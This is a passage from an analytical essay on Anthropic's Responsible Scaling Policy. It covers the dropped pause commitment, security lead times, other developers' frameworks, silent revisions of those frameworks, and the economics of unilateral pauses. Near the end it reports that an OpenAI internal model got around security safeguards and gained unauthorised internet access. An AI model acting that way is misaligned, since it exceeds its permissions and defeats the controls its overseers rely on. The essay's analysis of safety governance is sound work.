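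Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then. Anthropic could pause development, "potentially for years", or it could prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for example by releasing models only in very limited settings. Outside estimates support his view. The SL5 Task Force was aiming for 2028 or 2029, so a company that started in early 2026 would probably have been without the protection for the whole two years.

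An earlier start might have been enough. The task force's dates imply a lead time of 27 to 51 months, so a company that began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first policy, would have finished between December 2025 and December 2027. But it would have had to start without a detailed specification and persuade chip makers to build features that no other customer was asking for.

### Preparing for ASL-4

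The fullest public account of what happened inside Anthropic comes from Karnofsky, who was defending the change that followed. He says that the urgency and focus of the ASL-3 work disappeared, and that the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". By his account, Anthropic could either spend heavily on efforts that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that AI progress slowed or that governments imposed a pause on everyone.

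This fits the cost comparison, in which a distant target discourages preparation if the developer can easily change the rule. But a company that expected to stop would still have started preparing early, to make the stop shorter. The loss of urgency suggests that many people at Anthropic did not expect the company to go through with a pause of several years.

The rule also affected how the company judged its models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed AI R&D-5 or CBRN-4, it would have to slow down or stop on its own, which would badly hurt the business and, in Karnofsky's view, bring little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

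Outsiders can only partly check this. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, a judgment it admitted was subjective. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the most pressing risks from a model with harmful goals and explains how the company has dealt with them. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. GovAI notes that the company replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold, defined much like AI R&D-5, and no longer promised an affirmative case.

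Anthropic probably did not do this to avoid writing a report, because it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage from every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6 on the day of its ruling. But the judgement was hard even when the consequence was a report. The people making it would have been under far more pressure if it could have led to a pause of several years.

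### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed its earlier description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. It also divided its safeguards into those it plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It put security at roughly SL4 in the second group.

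Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes demanding recommendations for the industry. It recommends that a developer at the automated research threshold make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not cause catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. The developer should also be able to stop malicious insiders, including its chief executive. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded many insiders from the threats covered by its own ASL-3 standard. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans at the same threshold include research into unconventional security methods and central records of all its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for threats.

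Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that when a model clearly crossed a threshold, it could show governments and other companies what the model could do and ask them to act too. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". On biological weapons, for example, they passed most of the quick tests, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Because Anthropic itself was unsure, it had little hope of convincing anyone else.

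Chris Painter of METR was more pessimistic, taking the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that if there were no fixed threshold, danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm. But a threshold would not help much if nobody could tell whether a model had crossed it.

Anthropic's second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and serious discussion of AI safety had made little headway at the US federal level. Several commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, replied that Anthropic had helped create this climate. One argued that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often disparaged the idea of a pause, and that he could build political support by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. GovAI's researchers thought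 Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it really believed companies could not solve the problem separately. Defenders of the company answered that the new policy is a way of pushing for regulation, because governments can learn from it what safety would require of everyone. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei went further and proposed principles for AI legislation.

The third reason was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. To show the scale of the problem, Anthropic quoted RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible". But the security that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was roughly SL4. RAND had not called SL4 impossible, although reaching it would still have taken a long time. The quotation therefore supports Karnofsky's view that nobody could have stopped a state's top-priority operation in time, but it doesn't show that Anthropic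 could not have reached SL4.

Anthropic considered solving its problem by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### The escape clause it did not use

Anthropic's policy already allowed an exception to its commitment. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection, and if that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

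The old clause applied only if someone else was at or near the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was now willing to reach a threshold first, even if this substantially increased the risk. By his reading, Anthropic had presented the old clause as an emergency measure and had not said it would hold back only if every important competitor did too.

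Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause, and he doesn't think that would obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work to two incompatible plans, one ambitious but achievable and the other out of reach. He also expected that nobody would be alarmed when Anthropic invoked the clause, and that other developers would learn they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

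GovAI's researchers also thought that, to use the clause, Anthropic would have had to argue that its own models added little to the danger, and would have been tempted to do so even when this was false. They thought the company did better to drop the commitment openly than to keep it and escape it later, or to keep one it would not follow.

### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Most of the anger was about trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic benefited from this impression because it made people more willing to work for the company and less inclined to criticise it.

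In 2023, when someone complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Habryka and Mowshowitz cite this exchange as proof that Anthropic's staff presented the policy as binding. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, and that he had never claimed the company could not change them. He added that his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into law. He now considers that extremely unlikely, so he thinks people should have less faith in the approach.

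Karnofsky said he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, as other large projects of his had. He also said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. But another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, largely accepted the criticism. He wrote that the policy's first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those who had acted poorly.

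Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep its promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks stopping because of the old policy would look like self-sabotage. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for announcing the change before it needed to, instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. He wrote that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself was over, and that this was "better than pretending the experiment is working."

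Mowshowitz also worried that without the threat of having to stop, Anthropic would invest too little in safeguards and other developers would become less willing to make sacrifices of their own. Karnofsky disagrees on the first point because he thinks public goals and embarrassment were the main motivations for Anthropic's work on safeguards. On the second, he doubts that any leading company would have slowed down significantly because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in admitting it.

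GovAI's researchers were mostly opposed to the change at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They still thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so under the old policy would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. But they had never thought a pause was likely, and they valued the company's new commitment to publish regular assessments of its overall risk. One of their remaining worries was that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the greater openness.

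Changing the rule took Anthropic a year of internal argument and lost it some of its reputation among people who follow AI safety closely. These losses are R in the cost comparison, and they were evidently much smaller than the losses from stopping for years would have been. R may be smaller still next time, because a company loses less by breaking a promise that people no longer believe. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled that employees had reassured him in 2022 that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. After that assurance lapsed, they pointed to the scaling policy instead.

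A company can also be more cautious than its policy requires. Anthropic removed the references to hacking in version 3.0 of its policy. Six weeks later, it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities.

### What other developers promise

OpenAI has a rule much like the one Anthropic gave up. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it commits to halting further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The two-week halt in August 2026 is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to applying this rule.

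The same document lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition gives less assurance than it seems to, because OpenAI would only have to be more protective than the least careful competitor.

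Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the measures described might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It could therefore hold back its own safeguards even if no competitor had done anything dangerous.

Firm promises to stop were rare even before Anthropic withdrew its own. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They said a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot achieve the controls it needs. Most of the companies instead used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for a step as serious as a pause, and did not make clear who would make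 the final decision.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers scored what companies had written, so a careless company with a precise document would do better than a careful company with a vague one. But outsiders have little other evidence for predicting whether a company will stop.

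California's SB 53 does little to deter a large developer from changing the rules in its own framework. The developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that would lose billions by stopping development could easily afford this. It could also avoid the fine by amending the framework first, since the law then requires only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

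### Changes that companies do not announce

In *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to measure how much of this rewriting a reader would notice. He collected every public version he could find of the 12 companies' frameworks. He followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions and recorded whether each had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or stayed the same. He then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change.

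Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less binding. xAI made four of the 12 revisions and published no account of them. In the other eight, readers could not clearly identify 64% of the changes from the company's account. That figure includes cases where the company mentioned the general type of commitment but did not say what had happened to it. Without those cases, the share falls to 30%.

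| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
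| Microsoft first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |

Companies were also less likely to disclose that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. By the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, when Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had deleted the example of progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate and left only a substantial acceleration over historical rates. Without a number, the threshold is easier to interpret generously when a model gets close to it.

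Anthropic is the only company in the study that publishes marked-up versions showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions. One of these was the footnote about insiders, which critics attacked within days. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up version of 3.0, its largest revision. It explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments but didn't mention, for instance, that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

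Zhu does not claim that companies hide changes on purpose. People who summarize a revision may describe only the parts they care about. The study has a serious weakness, because Claude models did much of the classification and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample, they often disagreed with him about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. But their totals were similar, and they also found that most changes weakened a commitment. The counts also give every change equal weight, although Anthropic's decision to drop its pause matters far more than most of the other 85 changes in version 3.0. Anyone who read the announcement would have seen that commitments were being loosened.

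### Anthropic declares the threshold met

On 10 November 2026, nine months after it dropped the commitment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the research threshold. The announcement appeared in an amendment to its share prospectus, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

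Both statements can be true because the threshold can be reached in two ways under Anthropic's definition in version 3.4. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to that. The second is for Anthropic to see or expect AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with further acceleration likely to follow. Double the rate means two years of progress in one, so if better methods and more computing power normally made training nine times as effective each year, they would now make it 81 times as effective. In April Anthropic had made clear that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough.

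The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw an unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but the company had plausibly already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. On 5 November, the day METR published its review, AP (2026) reported an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before.

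Anthropic's announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's argument that people judge more honestly when the answer doesn't force them to stop. The company declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, when it could have kept pointing to its newest model. But it may have had other reasons. METR had just said publicly that the threshold might already have been crossed, and a company selling shares has legal reasons not to understate its risks. Outsiders also can't judge whether the forecast is sound, because Anthropic has withheld some of the figures behind it.

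Under the 2025 policy, the same finding might have stopped Anthropic from training more capable models. The company would have had to either show that its models were safely below AI R&D-5, which would have been hard with an assessment it called uncertain, or wait until it had security against state-level attackers. In November 2026, the security standard it publicly claimed to meet was still ASL-3, which falls short of that. It had started research projects on stronger security and, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), had finished an automated jailbreak-finding system ahead of schedule.

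The current policy required Anthropic only to carry out its own plans for the threshold, and the company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. On 30 November, nine months after giving up its promise to stop part of its work, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei announced the decision in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Eadicicco (2026) reported it in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

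This pause covers only general release. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, and it usually leaves six to 12 weeks between releases. Customers may therefore not notice a delay until late December, or perhaps February. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. After less than a week, it was too early to tell whether this pause would meet those conditions.

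## Would a delay caused by missing safeguards reduce risk?

Anthropic's November pause covers more than general release. The company has also put off pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A developer that obeyed a rule requiring an SL5 data centre, but didn't have one, might have to stop for much longer, perhaps two years or more, and the delay might not make anyone much safer.

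### What a stop could achieve

A stop would give researchers more time to learn to predict what a highly capable model would choose to do. They could study the newest model for two years, instead of a few months, before its developer built a better one.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose doubts that such a delay would produce much progress on alignment. She argues that alignment research, which tries to get models to pursue the goals their developers intend, is almost inseparable from capabilities research. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, and they mostly did theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. But a developer that stops at a capability threshold has just built a general-purpose model that researchers can experiment on.

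The delay may come at a good time. The researcher Tom Davidson thinks an international pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI can do much of the safety work, so he would rather have one in two years than now. A threshold like AI R&D-5 would stop a developer at about that point. But if the threshold also bars internal use, the developer's safety researchers can't use the model that would help them most.

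Governments could use the time too. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that Anthropic admits no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. A stop would also warn governments, and they might take it more seriously than a warning in an essay because stopping costs the developer money.

Finally, a delay would reduce the risk of theft, because thieves can't steal a model before it is trained. Suppose three developers each have an independent 4% chance per year of losing a catastrophically dangerous model to thieves. The chance of at least one theft is then about 11.5% a year. If one developer stopped before it had such a model, the chance would fall to about 7.8%.

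### When only the careful developer stops

That calculation assumes the other two developers carry on as before. Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its policy that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped alone, because the public faces the combined danger from all developers. If the others kept training and releasing models with weak protections, they would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

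Anthropic made a similar point in June in *When AI builds itself*, which supports a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify but says a unilateral pause would accomplish much less. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating a wider process of deliberation.

A short pause seems less likely than a long one to hold back safety research. A developer banned from training models can still sell its finished ones. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) suggests moving capability researchers to alignment and product work, which could speed up safety research for a while. Over two years, though, many customers would probably leave for better models, and the company could afford less computing power for any research.

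The company might keep some influence after losing the lead. Amodei says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a company can set this kind of example from second place.

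Anthropic's argument also depends on who would take over the lead. The world loses little if the next company is about as careful as the current leader, but if it is much less careful, the length of the current leader's lead matters a great deal.

### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose a developer has a six-month lead and stops for two years, while its competitors keep their speed. After six months, a competitor catches up and then overtakes it. At the end of the two years, the best model is only six months behind where it would otherwise have been, and the developer is 18 months behind its competitor. If only the leading developer stops, this therefore delays the frontier by the length of its lead or the length of the stop, whichever is shorter.

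But competitors may not keep their speed, because they partly follow the leader. They read its research, hire its staff, train on its models' answers and, in some cases, steal its work. They can go on using what the leader has already done until they catch up. After that, they have to make the discoveries themselves. If L is the lead, P is the length of the stop and f is the share of their speed that competitors lose once they catch up, then for any stop longer than the lead

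delay to the frontier = L + f(P − L)

The table gives this delay, in months, for a two-year stop. The last column covers the possibility that competitors speed up instead.

| Lead (months) | Competitors keep their speed | Competitors slow by a quarter | Competitors speed up by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7.5 | −3.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Nobody has measured f, and people disagree about whether it is positive or negative. Karnofsky expects that one developer stopping alone would motivate the others and help them raise money and recruit. If the developer that stopped had a two-month lead, the frontier could end up further ahead than if nobody had stopped.

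AI companies' leads over their competitors also seem to be short. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview put it six to 12 months ahead of many other companies, but OpenAI's Astra raised similar concerns about hacking within four months. The two companies were not measuring the same thing, but a lead of several months looks more realistic than one of two years.

Better security can slow competitors even if the leading developer doesn't stop development. If a quarter of competitors' progress comes from stolen work and the leader prevents further theft, a six-month lead would grow to 12 months over two years. The leader could then use that longer lead to stop development for a time.

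Version 3.0 keeps one narrow obligation to delay. In an appendix about competitors, Anthropic says that if it has a significant lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead.

People who oppose a unilateral pause often want careful companies to keep their lead and use it later. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says he would most like everyone, including governments, to pause together. His second choice is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants careful companies to stay ahead, use their lead to make their most powerful model safer, and release it just before less careful companies overtake them. He fears that telling the careful companies to stop now would ruin this fallback.

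In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this is functionally the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race, since the supposed good guys accelerate in both cases. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope lies in the fallback. But he tentatively expects that reasonable calls to stop would help even the fallback.

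A six-month lead allows at most six months of delay, even if a developer saves it for later. If Davidson is right, those months would be more useful once AI can do more of the safety research, but a competitor may have caught up by then.

### Catching up after the stop

Chips and training methods can keep improving while a developer is not allowed to train, so its models may improve suddenly when it resumes. Researchers call this overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* explains that a sudden jump could be worse than steady progress because safety researchers would have less time to work with each new generation of models, and society would have less time to get used to them. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* wrote that powerful AI would arrive later but "crunch time is shortened".

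The jump in capabilities after a pause could be large. RAND cited a historical rate at which better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. If that rate continued during a two-year ban on large training runs, the first run afterward could achieve as much as a run with eight times the computing power would have before the ban, even on the same chips. A complete stop to AI development would slow the work on methods too, but if only one developer stopped, all the others could continue that work.

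History offers little guidance. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says the ideal comparison would be a technology that depended on a steadily growing input, as AI depends on computing power, and was paused by something outside the field. It expresses doubt that one exists. Other technologies may have had no overhang because their progress depended on research into the technology itself, which a pause would stop. An objection published by AI Impacts is that AI may instead depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses.

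There are also reasons to expect a slower recovery. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that data centres needing more than a gigawatt typically take several years to build, and that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. If a pause also stopped this construction, nobody could quickly make up the lost time. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would break the momentum of investment and probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in the field. wolajacy opposes a pause for that reason, but a slump would also make rapid catch-up less likely.

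These arguments apply better to a pause by the whole industry than to one developer waiting for SL5. Investors could move their money to that developer's competitors, and chip makers would still have customers. The developer would also spend the delay building a secure data centre, possibly full of newer chips, and could start using it as soon as the rule allowed. Catch-up is therefore quite likely, though under better security.

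A pause could avoid the problem if it also restricted chips. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a proposal from a group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Most or all of the older chips would gradually go out of use. The group considers this feasible for at least a decade if world leaders would prefer to pause when confident that others were pausing too. A single company could not bring about these changes by stopping its own development.

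### The model that already exists

A developer usually discovers that it has reached a threshold by testing a model it has already trained. If it then stops training, it creates no further dangerous models, but the model it tested still has only the security that was already in place.

If a state has a 20% chance each year of stealing a model kept at SL3, the chance of theft over a two-year wait for SL5 is 36%. A developer that had already built the parts of SL5 that take longest to build, and needed only six months to activate them, would face a chance of about 11%. An unprepared developer therefore leaves its existing model exposed for longer, even while obeying the rule.

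A company can reduce the risk of theft by deleting the model's weights or moving them to an isolated network. Deletion works best if it reaches every copy, but safety researchers can then no longer study the model. An isolated network lets them continue, but it protects the weights less than SL5 would. A stolen model may also become less valuable once competitors have built equally capable ones, but by then more companies have dangerous models that could be stolen.

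The danger can also come from the model itself. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's delay was proactive and followed no such incident. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to improve later models. This leaves time to find problems first, but the model's weights exist throughout the wait.

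A developer could avoid the problem by stopping before it had a dangerous model, but it would need more reliable early-warning tests than Anthropic has managed to build.

### A warning or a false alarm?

A short stop could do more good than the delay alone if it persuaded others to act. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because he expects a company that stopped alone while the evidence was ambiguous to look "deluded and over-alarmist". He also thinks a company can argue for a general pause more credibly while it is winning. He accepts that a lone stop may one day be the best option, but he cannot specify the circumstances well enough to commit to it in advance.

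Even a proposal for a coordinated pause met with scepticism. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Internet Governance Project replied in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) that governments and companies would have strong incentives to cheat, and that nobody could enforce a pause on a large enough state.

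Irving makes the best case for the other side. In his version, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research and defines the stop around its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It invites other companies and governments to help strengthen the definition over time, and resumes training if nobody follows. He also disputes that a promise to stop only if others do is always easier to get. To keep such a promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what competitors were doing, which companies seldom do.

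A company that pauses alone can limit how much of its lead it loses by resuming work if the pause doesn't persuade others. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a three-month pause, which would leave a company with a six-month lead still three months ahead if nobody joined it. The post argues that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview had already changed politics, citing the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, who responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. Commenters replied that Anthropic had specific evidence about hacking in that case. One added that warnings to the US Treasury from financial institutions with large security budgets were harder to dismiss as hype.

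The need for evidence seems the stronger point. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been consistently candid and published no proof. He was back within days. A company that stopped development without explaining what it had found might be no more persuasive than the board was.

The evidence has improved since Karnofsky wrote in February 2026. By June, Amodei was calling the risks "undeniable", mainly because of what Mythos Preview had shown about hacking. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some training. This counts against the idea that competitors would only exploit a stop. But the companies were also reacting to a series of incidents, so it doesn't show that one company's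 stop would have persuaded the rest. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, warned that their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Evidence about automated research also remained less clear than evidence about hacking, and METR's judgement in November was divided.

A careful developer that stops alone reduces risk only if the stop is likely enough to bring about a general pause, and how likely it must be depends on the alternatives. Suppose the world has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe if the careful developer leads, 70% if its competitor leads and 95% if everyone pauses, and that a general pause won't happen unless the careful developer stops first. An open-ended lone stop then improves the odds only if it has more than a 40% chance of bringing about a general pause. If the competitor is nearly as careful, so that the world's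 chance is 78% when it leads, the stop needs only about a 12% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who see little difference between the leading companies are more willing to risk a lone stop.

A stop forced by missing safeguards fits Irving's plan badly. In his plan, the stop ends once it has failed to persuade anyone, but a forced stop ends only when the safeguard is ready, and the company might use up its lead long before then. The company may also have to stop when it merely cannot rule out the danger, which is when Karnofsky expects outsiders to be least impressed.

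### Protection without delay or delay without protection

A developer that reaches AI R&D-5 with a six-month lead and SL5 already running can protect its model from the start, keep its lead, and let its researchers use the model for safety work inside the secure area. A developer with the same lead but without SL5 has to stop for two years, which delays the frontier by six months if its competitors keep their speed. It either keeps its model under weaker security or deletes it, and a competitor soon has a similar model that could be stolen. The risk of theft is clearly lower in the first case.

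SL5 does much less to reduce the danger from a model with harmful goals. Six months of extra research might reduce that danger more, especially if other companies also stopped during that time. But a developer that prepared its security in advance can also choose to stop, with its model secured and its lead intact, though its security rule won't require it to.

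## Can a rule be written so that developers prepare early or actually stop?

A rule can change what a developer does only by changing the drawbacks of the options compared earlier. It can make preparation less expensive or better timed, make a delay less damaging, or be harder to abandon. Companies and legislators have tried most of these approaches.

### Checkpoints that start the work

A developer has little reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard when its models have only a 5% chance of reaching the trigger. A checkpoint, an earlier level of ability at which it starts preparing but doesn't have to stop, lets it wait for better information. Suppose its models have a 10% chance of passing the checkpoint, and a 50% chance of reaching the trigger if they do. Once a model passes the checkpoint, spending $2 billion is worthwhile because it avoids a 50% chance of losing $24 billion.

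Anthropic put a checkpoint of this kind in its October 2024 policy, to be reached when a model could complete, without help, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By then, the company aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard or be close to it. It would then also specify the safeguards for automated AI research and start testing for that threshold directly.

The checkpoint replaced a stricter rule. Under the 2023 policy, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered ASL-3 automatically. Anthropic later decided that this ability didn't justify the standard. A critic complained in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post, that the company now promised to look more closely but didn't commit to any particular action.

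In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 passed one coding test and failed another. It wrote a good enough program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file in 15 of 46 attempts, above the 20% pass mark. On a set of 42 harder problems, it needed to solve more than half but averaged 16.6. Anthropic concluded that the first test had become too easy to rule anything out. The split result did no harm, because the company was activating ASL-3 that month anyway over weapons risks.

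But this checkpoint led only to ASL-3. It didn't start work on protection against states, which Anthropic would need for AI R&D-5 and had not yet worked out in detail. The SL5 Task Force's target implies a lead time of 27 to 51 months, and Anthropic declared the research threshold met less than 18 months after the split result. Even if that result had started work on SL5, the company would have been between nine and 33 months short. To give enough warning, a checkpoint would have had to be triggered between August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and August 2024. Checkpoints suit filters that take months to build, but for a secure data centre, a fixed start date is probably more reliable than a test.

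### Public goals with dates

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to lower a goal just because it failed to carry it out. The Roadmap therefore gives Anthropic more reason to prepare, because neglecting preparation would be embarrassing, but no added reason to stop if a safeguard is missing.

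The table gives the goals that bear on security, as recorded in the October update by Anthropic (2026) and in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start research projects on extreme security | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
| List what an isolated research environment would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
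| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Record all critical AI development centrally and have AI search the records for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

By its own account, Anthropic has met three of the five. The isolated research environment is the closest of them to SL5. In May Anthropic postponed that work by four and a half months to move people to the long list of improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Its engineers then built small prototypes and ran real work in them to measure the lost productivity, which is useful because hardly anyone has measured how much such security slows work. But they did little on the matching physical controls, which were in the original plan and are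 among the parts of SL5 that are slow to build.

The Roadmap's record outside security is also mixed. Anthropic's automated jailbreak finder matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. But in October Anthropic retired an alignment goal that was due on the 1st, having tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended.

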